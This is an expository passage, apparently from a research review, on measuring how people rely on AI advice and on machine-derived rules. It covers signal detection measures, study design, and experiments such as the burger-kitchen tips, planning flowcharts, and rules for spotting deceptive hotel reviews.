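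Suppose one reviewer follows 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. Her *d′* is 1.68 and her *c* is 0. A colleague follows 93% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, so his *d′* is 1.73 and his *c* is −0.61. Their similar *d′* values mean that they tell right advice from wrong almost equally well, and his lower *c* means that he has a lower threshold for following advice.

In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people adopted contrary advice an average of 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were both poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any.

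The calculation also changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged hotel reviews with advice from a simple text classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. Participants who saw no explanations rejected most advice, whether it was right or wrong. They followed about 30% of right advice (a relative AI reliance of 29.59%) and 28% of wrong advice (a relative self-reliance of 71.87%), which gives a *d′* of 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance score as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice. Among participants who saw which words had influenced the classifier, relative AI reliance was 38.87% and relative self-reliance was 69.45%. Their *d′* was 0.23, which is better but still close to guessing.

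A criterion of 0 is not always best. Berger and colleagues point out that when the AI is much more accurate than the person, the person should lean towards following it. In their hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people could have become much more accurate just by accepting more advice. In their book-review data, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so only a much better ability to tell right advice from wrong would have helped.

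Small samples can produce a false-alarm rate of 100%, which makes *z* infinite. This happens, for example, if a reviewer follows the AI on all 10 texts where it is wrong. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which studies whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%.

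### Why these measures fail for rules

Every measure so far compares the person's decision with an answer from the AI. A reviewer given the rule "distrust any text whose cited source you cannot find" has no such answer. Researchers can't even calculate an agreement rate until they decide what the rule implies about each text.

She may also misapply the rule. If she mistypes a search and rejects a text as a result, she believes she is following the rule, but a researcher who counted the rejection as an override would conclude that she distrusts it. Or she may forget the rule and reject a text because it is badly argued, and her decision will look like compliance if the source is also missing.

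Reviewers can also reach different verdicts from the same rule without making a mistake, because its wording is open to interpretation. When looking for a source, one reviewer gives up after a minute and another telephones the archive. If the source is behind a paywall and only the abstract is visible, some will say they have found it and others will not.

Texts whose source turns up at once fall outside the rule, so they cannot count for or against reliance.

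Longer AI answers raise related problems. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language model output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes over-reliance harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have mostly tested existing measures on tasks with a fixed right answer, where people either accept or reject the advice. With a rule, though, researchers can often work out the missing verdict.

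### Deriving the answer that a rule implies

Before the experiment, at least two independent coders can apply the rule to every case. They should see the rule's exact wording and the same evidence as the participants, but not the correct verdicts or anyone's decisions. For the reviewer's rule, this means fixing the search results, for instance by using a closed library of sources. Each coder marks every text as "distrust", "trust", "the rule does not apply" or "unclear". The reviewer's rule should never lead to "trust", but other rules may.

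The researchers next check how often the coders agree. Suppose that, on 100 texts, each coder marks 30 as "distrust" and 70 as "does not apply", and they agree on 90. They would agree on about 58 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.76. The researchers should keep the 10 disputed texts in a separate group, because if they assigned each one a single correct label, they would later count some participants' reasonable readings as errors.

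The AI that wrote the rule should not be the only coder. It may draw on knowledge that the wording leaves out, and so apply a better rule than the one people received.

Once each case has an implied verdict, the exceptions are the cases where it differs from a specialist's correct verdict. All the earlier measures then apply, with the implied verdict in place of the AI's answer. Relative AI reliance becomes the share of initially wrong decisions that people correct when the rule is right, and relative self-reliance becomes the share of initially right decisions that they keep when the case is an exception.

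To tell an override from a misapplication, researchers still have to ask people what they thought the rule implied. The table shows the possibilities for a text that the coders marked "distrust".

| What the reviewer thinks the rule implies | Her decision | How it looks from the decision alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Reject | Compliance | Compliance |
| Distrust | Pass | Override | Override |
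| Nothing, because she thinks she found the source | Pass | Override | Misapplication |
| Nothing, because she thinks she found the source | Reject | Compliance | Her own judgment |

The question itself may remind people to use the rule, so it is better to ask it after the decision, and to ask only some participants.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer judges 100 texts to which a rule applies. The rule gives the right verdict on 80, and the other 20 are exceptions.

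| | Right without help | Right with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80 texts that fit the rule | 56 (70%) | 74 (92.5%) |
| 20 exceptions | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| All 100 texts | 70 (70%) | 82 (82%) |

Her overall accuracy rises by 12 points, but her accuracy on exceptions drops from 70% to 40%. She still does better than the rule, which would get 80 right if someone applied it mechanically. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone, so by that standard she relies on the rule appropriately despite the drop on exceptions.

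Signal detection theory helps explain this. When she has the rule, her verdicts match the rule's on 92.5% of the texts that fit it and 60% of the exceptions, which gives a *d′* of 1.19 and a *c* of −0.85. Without help, they match on 70% of the texts that fit and 30% of the exceptions, which gives a *d′* of 1.05 and a *c* of 0. The rule makes her only slightly better at telling the two kinds of text apart. Its main effect is to shift her towards its verdict, which raises her accuracy because the texts that fit outnumber the exceptions by four to one.

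How long it continues to pay depends on the share of exceptions, *e*. The rule adds 22.5 points of accuracy on texts that fit and takes away 30 points on exceptions, so the overall change is

0.225(1 − *e*) − 0.30*e* = 0.225 − 0.525*e*.

This reaches zero when *e* is 0.225 ÷ 0.525, or about 43%. If more than 43% of the texts are exceptions, the reviewer would be better off without the rule. The calculation assumes that she handles each kind of text as before, but someone who kept seeing the rule fail might override it more often.

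The break-even point also holds only if all mistakes are equally bad. If a mistake on an exception does three times as much harm as one on an ordinary text, the benefit disappears at the original 20%, since 0.225 × 0.80 = 3 × 0.30 × 0.20. This could matter a great deal if the exceptions are, for example, the only surviving accounts of a town's history.

The table does not contain enough information to calculate her relative AI reliance. On the texts that fit, she may have corrected 18 of her 24 mistakes, or corrected 20 and changed two correct verdicts to wrong ones. Telling these cases apart requires a record of both her decisions on each text.

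### A study that would compare rules with answers

A direct comparison needs at least four randomly assigned groups. One group gets no help, one gets an answer on each case, one gets a rule, and one gets both. The rule and the answers should come from the same AI.

That alone doesn't make the comparison fair, because an AI may give better answers than its own short rule implies. The simplest remedy is to have the AI apply its rule to each case, check that the result matches the coders' verdict, and show that result as the answer. The answers are then wrong on the same cases as the rule. Another group could receive the AI's ordinary answers, to show how much people lose when the AI has to compress its knowledge into a rule.

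**Planted exceptions.** Exceptions to the rule may be too rare to study in a natural sample. Researchers should include a known number, perhaps 20 in 100, and report accuracy on them separately. Readers can then use the method in the worked example to estimate the overall effect for a workplace with more or fewer exceptions. If half the cases were exceptions, people would soon notice that the rule was poor, and researchers would learn little about reliance on rules that usually work.

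Each exception should contain something that a careful person could notice, such as an archive's catalogue number beside the missing source. Otherwise, following the rule is not over-reliance, because nobody could have done better. Results from the group without help can be used to check whether people notice these clues. Researchers could also tell everyone about one failure halfway through to see which group learns more from it.

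Twenty exceptions are too few to measure one person's reliance precisely. If she gets 8 right, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. With 100 people in each group, each group makes 2,000 decisions on exceptions, but decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 2,000 decisions carry about as much information as 690 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of roughly 7 or 8 points between two groups. Drawing the exceptions from a larger pool would also keep the result from depending on 20 particular texts.

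Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can only be calculated if people record a judgment before seeing the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for this first judgment, at least in part of the study. But asking for it also changes what people do. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may cling to their first decision, and that many real decisions don't include this step. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Those who judged first came closer to following the AI as often as they should, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

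Unaided first judgments are harder to collect for rules than for answers. Researchers can hide each answer until the person has judged that case, but once she has read a rule, she knows it for every later case and can no longer judge those cases unaided. People in the rule group would therefore have to judge a whole set of cases before they see the rule, and then judge the set again. To keep the comparison fair, the other groups should follow the same order.

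Ideally, a study would record first judgments from only half of the participants in each group. Researchers can measure reliance in that half and use the other half to see how people behave when help is available from the start. In the no-help group, the participants who judge the cases twice show how many decisions change merely because people look again.

Raees and Papangelis note that experiments rarely measure whether people lose skills through over-reliance. A study of reliance should therefore end by testing participants on new cases without help, once immediately and once several weeks later. Practice on the first test could improve results on the second, so a random half of each group should take only the later one.

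Both tests need ordinary cases, exceptions, and cases the rule does not cover. After the last test, participants who had the rule should write down what they remember of it. If they do better than the no-help group on ordinary cases but worse on exceptions, they are probably still applying the rule from memory. If they do better on all three kinds of case, including those the rule does not cover, their own judgment has probably improved.

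## Experiments that give people machine-found strategies

Several research teams have had a machine search for a good strategy, put it into a form that people can use, and measured whether people then made better decisions. Participants in these experiments relied on a rule, but none of the experiments had a group that received answers, so they cannot show which form of help is better. Most of the strategies came from small programs that researchers trained on a single game. The results are therefore better evidence of how people treat a machine's rule than of how good a rule a current AI system could find.

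### How an algorithm chooses a tip

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, built a game in which the player manages a burger kitchen. Four burgers each need chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the player assigns these jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, trying to finish in as few time steps as possible. The workers have different speeds, which players discover only by giving them jobs. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12, but the server plates one in a single step while the chef needs 6. A slow worker can hold up a burger for a long time, so it is sometimes better to leave her idle until a more suitable job comes up.

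A tip in this game has the form "if this condition holds, take this action", and the player otherwise plays as before. The algorithm looks for the tip that would most raise the expected reward when added to how the player already plays. The most important part of perfect play may not be the best tip, since players may already do that part well.

The algorithm starts from records of people playing without tips. It also uses a neural network that learned to play nearly perfectly by reinforcement learning, which means trying out actions and favouring those that lead to more reward. The researchers used this network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward a player can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing perfectly from then on. Each time step costs one point, so a higher *Q* means an earlier finish. The algorithm then goes through the recorded games and scores every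 candidate tip:

gain from the tip ≈ average over games of Σ [*Q*(*s*, tip's action) − *Q*(*s*, player's action)]

The sum covers every moment when the tip applies. If the player's move left 20 steps to go and the tip's move would have left 18, the tip gains 2 points for that moment. A tip that corrects a common but harmless mistake therefore scores lower than one that corrects a mistake that adds many steps.

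The formula relies on two simplifications. Following a tip leads a player into situations she would not otherwise have met, and the old records may not cover them. Bastani and colleagues assume that this change is small. They also score each tip as if the player would always follow it, because they could not predict how often people would.

The researchers made other choices to keep the tips usable. They merged instructions about single burgers into counts, such as "Server should cook twice". They dropped tips that applied in fewer than 10% of situations and tips that conflicted with the network more than half the time. They also gave people one tip at a time, because players in pilot tests could not use combinations of tips.

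### What the tips did in the kitchen

The game had two versions. In the normal version, people played three rounds with all three workers. In the disrupted version, they played two rounds with all three, then the chef left and they played four more with only the sous-chef and the server.

First, 183 people played the normal version and 172 played the disrupted one, all without tips, and their games supplied the records. These players also voted for the tip they thought would most help newcomers, from a list of 13 or 14 that included the algorithm's choice. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers then randomly divided new players, 1,317 in the normal version and 1,011 in the disrupted one, into four groups. One group got no tip, one got the algorithm's tip, and one got the tip with the most votes. The last group got a tip from a naive algorithm designed to copy the most frequent actions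 of perfect play, whether or not they saved time.

In the normal kitchen, the algorithm's tip was "Chef should never plate". It cut the average number of steps in the last round from 23.86 to 22.99, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 22.5). With this tip, 35% of players reached the optimum of 20 steps, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

The differences were starker after the chef left.

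| Source of the tip | Tip in the disrupted kitchen | Average steps, first round without the chef | Average steps, last round | Reached the optimum of 34 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | None | 38.73 | 37.82 | Under 1% |
| Algorithm | "Server should cook twice" | 38.19 | 37.14 | 19% |
| Earlier players' vote | "Server should cook once" | 38.26 | 37.62 | Under 1% |
| Naive algorithm | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | 38.74 | 38.37 | Under 1% |

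Almost nobody found perfect play without the algorithm's tip. Yet players who got the tip did better than those who didn't by an average of only 0.68 steps. The algorithm had predicted a gain of 2.32 steps, but that estimate was for the slowest quarter of players if they all followed the tip.

Most players did not follow the algorithm's tip. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri report compliance rates of 24% to 48% for that tip and 83% to 88% for the tip that earlier players had chosen. The algorithm's tip looked absurd at first because players had just spent two rounds learning to keep the slow server away from the stove, and following it meant letting her cook half the burgers. Compliance rose from round to round as players got used to the smaller kitchen.

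Players seem to have learned more than the tip stated. Perfect play without the chef also requires the server to chop exactly once, which no tip mentioned. Players with the algorithm's tip did this more often than the others, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that these players combined the tip with their own experience. But part of the difference may arise because a server who cooks twice is busy for 24 of the 34 steps and has little time left to chop.

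The researchers did not tell players who had written the tips. Differences in compliance must therefore come from what the tips recommended, and the experiment cannot show whether knowing that a tip came from an AI would change how often people followed it. The researchers could easily have added a group that received answers, since the network could have named the next job at every step. Players who followed these answers would have finished close to the optimum, possibly without learning why the server has to cook. Players kept their tip until the end of the game, so the researchers did not test how they played without it.

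### Why people left a good tip unused

Some of these players wanted to follow the tip but couldn't, so low compliance isn't necessarily a sign of distrust. Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 people who had received the tip "Server should cook twice" and compared them with what each person had done. Some treated the tip as a rule they had to obey. Others took it as a hint to use the server more, or as something to try once. Many ignored it at first because it seemed wrong.

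The players' results depended partly on luck. One player ignored the tip for two rounds and finished in 38 steps both times, then tried it because nothing else was working and finished in 34 both times. Another tried it at once, needed 41 steps, dropped it, and finished each of the other three rounds in 38. The second player tested the tip sensibly but drew the wrong conclusion, because letting the server cook twice saves time only when the rest of the schedule fits around it. A third player followed the tip in all four rounds but never finished in fewer than 36 steps.

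The tip's wording also caused trouble. One player asked, "Does chopping count as cooking?" Another lost track of how often the server had cooked. Neither seems to have overridden the tip on purpose.

Lee and Sinchaisri then ran the game with 60 new people and, before each round without the chef, asked them whether they intended to follow the tip. In the first two of these rounds, intention did not significantly predict whether the server cooked twice. In the last two it did, but weakly (correlations of 0.29 and 0.32). When asked what had held them back at any point, 65% agreed that the tip was counterintuitive, 57% that following it had led to bad results, and 47% that it was hard to put into practice. Fifty-seven percent also agreed that they had worried experimenting would cost them money, since they earned a bonus for fast rounds.

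People who said they liked structure and rules were more likely to follow the tip straight away. This finding is tentative, because the study measured each personality trait with a single question and reported more than 100 correlations, some of which would look significant by chance. Even among people who had at first judged the tip flawed and did not intend to follow it, 47% agreed that it had shown them ideas they would not have thought of.

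### From flowcharts to step-by-step instructions

Falk Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany tried to give people a complete procedure for deciding what to look at and when to stop looking, rather than a tip, which covers only one part of a strategy.

In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. Twelve places in the tree hide gains or losses, and before choosing a path the player can look at any of them for $1 of game money each. A good strategy weighs what a look might reveal against its cost.

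The researchers calculated the best strategy for each version of the game with dynamic programming, an exact method for problems small enough not to need the trial and error of reinforcement learning. An algorithm called AI-Interpret then took 64 sample runs of the strategy, grouped similar ones, and searched for a short logical formula that described as many runs as possible. The researchers translated this formula by hand into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about each place, ending in "Click it" or "Don't click it".

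This made it possible to measure how much simplifying the strategy lowered the score. When the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the paths, the flowchart's rule was to check the ends until the best possible prize turned up, and then stop. Following it perfectly earned 39.17 points per round, 98% of what the full strategy earned. When the largest amounts were near the start, following the flowchart earned 94%. When they were equally large everywhere, it earned only 75%, because the best strategy for that version was too complicated for a short rule to capture.

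Three experiments compared people who had the flowchart with people who had no help. The table gives medians.

| Where the largest amounts were | People analysed | Looks that fitted the flowchart, without and with it | Expected points per round, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the paths | 157 | 46.6% and 74.1% | 33.25 and 36.80 |
| Near the start | 146 | 44.7% and 65.7% | 22.85 and 24.45 (not significant) |
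| Equal everywhere | 119 | 33.5% and 54.0% | 4.00 and 6.20 |

The flowchart did not significantly raise scores when the largest amounts were near the start, where most people look first anyway. A machine-found rule helped more when it contradicted a habit.

These experiments are weak evidence about whether people would choose to follow such a rule, because the researchers told people with the flowchart to follow it and paid them for doing so. They paid the comparison groups for their scores. People with the flowchart still often departed from it, but given their instructions and pay, many of these departures were probably mistakes in applying it.

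A fourth experiment, with 440 people, came a little closer to comparing a rule with an answer. Half had a flowchart. The other half learned after each round whether their first move had been right and, if not, which move they should have made, and they had to wait longer after worse mistakes. The median expected score was 20.10 with the flowchart and 14.25 with the feedback. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that flowcharts work better than this common way of training people. But the flowchart was still on the screen during the test, while the feedback came too late to help with the round it was about, so the experiment compared current help with past practice. The flowchart again made no significant difference when the largest amounts were near the start.

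Flowcharts were also tedious. A player had to think of a place to look at, run it through the questions, and often start again with another. Becker and colleagues tested whether people would find a list of steps easier to follow. They gave 21 people the most complicated flowchart and another 21 a hand-written list of steps for the same strategy, with coloured labels in place of the technical terms. With the written steps, an average of 85.2% of looks fitted the strategy, compared with 68.8% with the flowchart, and people took 21.0 seconds per decision instead of 31.6. The task did not reveal what the numbers were for, so the result shows only how easily people could carry out the instructions.

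The group next wrote an algorithm that automatically turns the logical formula into such steps, using a small dictionary of terms for each task. The researchers tested the instructions on two more realistic problems and analyzed data from 109 people. This time they presented the instructions as advice that people could ignore, and they paid everyone based on performance.

In the road-trip task, people planned a route to one of several cities with an airport and paid $10 each time they looked up a hotel price. Hotels along the way cost $30 to $45. Most airport hotels cost $260 to $380, but one cost only $20. The advice was to "look up the prices of the most distant hotels" until finding the lowest possible price or checking them all. Each dollar saved was worth a point, and the average score rose from 237.4 to 276.3 points with the advice. In the mortgage task, people could reveal three interest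 rates before choosing among three loans, and the advice was to check the rates for the last 25 years first. With the advice, people chose the cheapest loan 80.7% of the time, up from 46.8%.

People followed the advice more closely in the mortgage task, where 82.9% of looks fitted it, than in the road-trip task, where 49.8% did. In the road-trip task, each look cost money and people had to search by typing in a city's name. When people departed from the advice, they most often started with the nearest outcome (35% of such rounds), as they would have without help. In another 31.4% of these rounds, they began correctly but then stopped following the advice, usually at the second step.

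Becker and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether people understood why distant outcomes mattered or simply did as they were told. The tasks could hardly have shown the difference, because looking far ahead was always the right strategy. No participant had to be or advise, for example, a borrower who expected to sell the house in three years and had little reason to look further ahead, since the last 25 years of interest would barely concern her.

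### Strategies that people copy from machines

People can also learn a strategy by watching a machine use it and working out the rule themselves. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) studied whether such strategies spread from person to person and survive once the machine is gone.

In one study, 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network in which every link won or lost points. Players who avoided losses could earn up to 2,000 points, while those who accepted three early losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 points each and earn up to 2,650. A reinforcement-learning program that trained on 1,000 networks discovered this strategy within five minutes. In all-human groups, one person out of 600 discovered it.

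The researchers arranged the participants into 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched and repeated that player's moves on four networks, and tried each network alone. The player then solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

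All 15 populations that started with machines picked up the strategy. Nine kept it in every later generation, and six lost it at some point. In the second generation, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine, although nobody told them which players were machines. By the last generation, every player in these populations had learned through a chain of players that began with a machine. But these populations' advantage over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the second generation to about 229 in the fifth.

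Each network was new to the players, so they were not merely repeating memorised moves. In each later generation, between 30% and 50% of players also described in their own words the strategy of accepting losses. So at least some people can turn a machine's example into a rule they can state and use without the machine.

But the researchers had designed the task to make this possible. In pilot tests, people either found the strategy without a machine or could not learn it even with one, and the final version fell between these extremes. The researchers also removed about 9% of the networks they generated, because avoiding losses worked better on them than the machine's strategy of seeking losses. The strategy's survival in nine of 15 populations therefore shows that a machine's discovery can last, but not how often that would happen.

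A little evidence suggests that the same can happen among experts. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study in which researchers extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and showed four grandmasters positions in which the program used them. The grandmasters could apply the ideas after only a few examples. Four players are too few to estimate how often such teaching works, and grandmasters are unusually good at seeing the point of a strange move. A beginner might need a written rule, or might not benefit at all.

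### Putting experts' know-how into words

Language models can also produce rules by reading a record of what skilled people did and writing down the principles behind it, including ones those people would not have mentioned.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a pupil made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply, and asked it to write out the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

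People who had never tutored mathematics then studied one of the guides and wrote replies to five pupils' mistakes. The analysis covered 456 people in five groups. GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and the researchers measured how far each reply fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance | Average shortfall from experts, in points |
|---|---|
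| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written from conversations but limited to three | 0.46 |
| Guide based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written from conversations with no limit | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide did significantly better than each of the others. The model needed both the conversations and enough space to write down what it found in them, which fits the earlier point that a short rule has to leave things out. The longer guide was not too much for these novices, whereas the combinations of tips were too much for people in the kitchen experiment. The novices could read the guide at their own pace, and a tutor does not have to coordinate three workers while following it.

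The gain was narrower than the paper's title suggests. Compared with the experts' guide, GPT-4o's guide made the novices' replies more caring (by 0.82 points) but not significantly more useful. The steps in GPT-4o's guide included acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending with encouragement. In the experts' guide, encouragement was only one of ten options under a broader step, so a novice could easily miss it.

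GPT-4o also wrote the winning guide and scored the replies, so its scores may be biased towards the kind of tutoring it tends to recommend. Cho and colleagues report consistent findings with other language models, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to GPT-4o, but the models could share the same bias. No pupils received the replies, so the experiment did not test whether warmer replies help anyone learn fractions.

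The comparison with the unguided group has another weakness. The researchers excluded people who could not tell which steps their guide had left out, a check that makes sense only for people who had a guide. They kept 99 of about 100 people in the unguided group but only 85 to 94 in each of the other groups, so the people kept in the guided groups may have been more attentive from the start. This matters less when comparing one guide with another.

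The experiment had no group that received AI-written answers, but the same paper includes some data on how one might have performed. When GPT-4o wrote replies using the unrestricted guide, it scored them 0.68 points above the experts' replies, on a slightly different scale. A novice who copied such a reply might therefore have outscored everyone who wrote their own. But novices who had studied the guide might have been better at handling the next pupil alone.

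### Odd rules that work and plausible rules that do not

The evidence that people under-rely on sound but strange rules is fairly strong. At most 48% of players followed the kitchen tip in any round, although it was the only tip that led an appreciable number of people to play perfectly. In the road-trip task, only about half of the looks were consistent with advice that would have saved people money. Some of this under-reliance came from failing to apply the rule, but refusing it was also understandable, because a rule that contradicts experience is usually wrong and the kitchen players had no way to know that this one was sound.

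The network players saw how many points each player had earned before choosing whom to copy, so they did know how well a strategy had worked. They adopted an equally strange strategy much more readily than the kitchen players did. They also watched a whole solution from start to finish, whereas the kitchen tip did not say when the server should cook. Either difference, or the tasks themselves, could explain the contrast. A simple experiment would give some kitchen players the tip alone, give others the tip and tell them that 19% of the people who received it reached the optimum against under 1% of those who did not, and show a third group a complete game.

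A record of success is useful only if people can see it and if it reflects the strategy more than luck. In Brinkmann and colleagues' computer simulations, good strategies did not spread when rewards were very noisy. This is a problem for a rule about choosing a mortgage, because a borrower may wait decades to learn whether the advice was good and will never know how the other loans would have turned out.

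Over-reliance on plausible but wrong rules is hard to find in these experiments. The tip "Server should cook once" was wrong, and more than 80% of the people who received it complied. But people with no tip had the server cook once about as often, so most of those who complied were probably doing what they would have done anyway. People given the tip also finished slightly faster than people without one, in 37.62 steps against 37.82. The tip was not very wrong, since Lee and Sinchaisri note that a player can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking once. On average, then, these results show no sign of over-reliance, and at worst the tip confirmed a belief that kept people from looking for something better.

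The naive algorithm's tip did more damage. "Sous-chef should plate twice" is true of perfect play, so a player who followed it correctly made no mistake. Yet people who received it improved by only 0.37 steps over the four rounds, while people with no tip improved by 0.91. Checking whether the tip was correct would not have revealed this problem. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the tip misled players because it concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to save much time, and didn't address cooking, the bottleneck. Compliance with the tip was fairly low, so following it may not fully explain the harm. Players may have focused on the wrong part of the problem, as the theory of attention predicts, or learned less because they spent effort on an unhelpful tip before giving up on it.

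None of the experiments tested whether people notice when a generally good rule fails in a particular case. The kitchen players had the same orders in every round, and the network researchers had removed the awkward networks. The closest test involved a rule that players had worked out themselves, that the server should never cook while the chef was present. After the chef left, the researchers told players that the best strategy had changed, but after all four rounds without him, 24% of the first players still voted for "Server should never cook" as the best advice to pass on.

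## Experiments that compare rules, explanations and recommendations

The kitchen and flowchart experiments mostly compared people who had a machine's rule with people who had no help. Other researchers have compared several forms of AI help, often including answers. None of their experiments meets the conditions for a fair comparison of rules with answers, but some come close enough to suggest the benefits and drawbacks of giving people an answer.

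### A rule or examples behind an answer

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of explaining an AI's answer. People judged from photographs of 24 plates of food whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was wrong on six plates. Of the 102 people analysed, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's answers and 65 saw its answers with explanations.

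Those 65 people saw one kind of explanation in each half of the experiment. The "inductive" kind showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. The "deductive" kind listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues describe these lists as general rules, but they didn't state the rule. The list "avocado, bacon" supports the answer "high in fat" only if the reader supplies the rule that avocado and bacon are fatty.

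| What people saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 46% | | |
| Answer only | 68% | | |
| Answer with similar plates | 74% (both kinds of explanation together) | 78% | 63% |
| Answer with ingredient list | 74% (both kinds of explanation together) | 81% | 48% |

People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed examples (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred the lists, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The averages give a *d′* (a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong) of about 0.83 with the lists and 1.10 with the examples. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

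Examples may have helped because they made the AI's mistakes easier to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could compare the churros with four photographs of fries. A list can also reveal a mistake, but the reader has to compare words with a picture. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and accepted the AI's answer instead.

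In a companion experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and this time they trusted the version with examples more. So how well people can predict an AI's decisions from its explanations, or how much they like those explanations, is a poor guide to whether they will catch its mistakes. However, all the explanations came with an answer, so this experiment tested rules as justifications.

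### Rules for judging texts without the answer

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, gave people rules for telling genuine hotel reviews from ones by paid writers who had only imagined a stay, then left them to judge alone. A simple model that weighs individual words got 86.3% of the reviews right. Lai and colleagues took six guidelines from research papers that had used such models. Genuine reviews, for example, have more about rooms and locations, while deceptive ones have more superlatives and more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip.

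The researchers randomly assigned 480 people to six groups of 80. One group had no training. The others read the guidelines, studied ten labelled examples picked in one of three ways, or did both. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. All the trained groups got about 60% right. Only the guidelines and the randomly picked examples did significantly better than no training, and no kind of training did significantly better than another. People thought more highly of the guidelines than these results justify. Of those who had both guidelines and examples, 90% called the training useful.

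One problem was that participants had to remember the guidelines, which were no longer shown once the judging began. In a small study with 16 students, those who had read the guidelines complained that there were too many to remember. The guidelines also describe only tendencies. Many happy guests write "the best hotel in Chicago", and the guidelines include no method for weighing two superlatives against a precise description of the bathroom.

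*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, 2025) tested rules that two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, had written after reading research papers and labelled texts. For each task, the researchers chose three rules, mainly by how much the model's accuracy fell without them. One rule for recognising AI-written stories was that humans make more grammar and punctuation mistakes. Participants with the rules identified 73.1% of stories correctly, compared with 58.9% for those without them. On hotel reviews, the rules raised accuracy from 57.1% to 64.6%. When asked which rules they had used for each text, participants marked at least one in over 90% of cases.

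People may have gained as much from these rules as they would have from the model's answers. GPT-4o mini, working from a larger set of such rules, classified only about 69% of similar stories correctly, so a participant who copied its answers would have done no better than the group with three rules. However, the model and the participants may have judged different stories, and the human samples were small. The accuracy figures also combine ordinary stories with exceptions, such as a human story that somebody had proofread. A rule about how AI models wrote in 2024 may already be out of date.

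The wording of a rule matters too. "Chicago", the word in Lai and colleagues' title, predicts deception for no obvious reason, and people who saw it highlighted made up their own explanations. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) asked four language models to explain 30 such words, which produced nine patterns, including that deceptive reviews often use prominent place or brand names. Qu and colleagues also report an earlier experiment with 220 people. Without an AI answer, those given patterns detected deception significantly better than those given only the words.

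A rule based on a pattern might also work on new cases where a rule based on a specific word fails. "Distrust reviews that mention Chicago" is useless for hotels in Houston, but a rule about place names still applies there. Qu and colleagues trained classifiers on Chicago reviews and tested them on reviews from three other cities. The classifier that used only words got 74% right, and the one that used only patterns got 72%. Using both raised accuracy to 78%, which suggests that the patterns added information the words lacked. Patterns alone also beat words alone on F1 (0.75 against 0.70), a score that combines the share of fakes a classifier catches with the share of flagged reviews that are actually fake.

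Their results also show how much accuracy is lost when a model is turned into readable advice. Given the nine patterns, the four language models judged 60% to 70% of the Chicago reviews correctly, only two to five percentage points better than without them. The word-weighing model had reached 86% on the same collection. People who score 60% or 65% with such rules may therefore be applying them about as well as anyone could.

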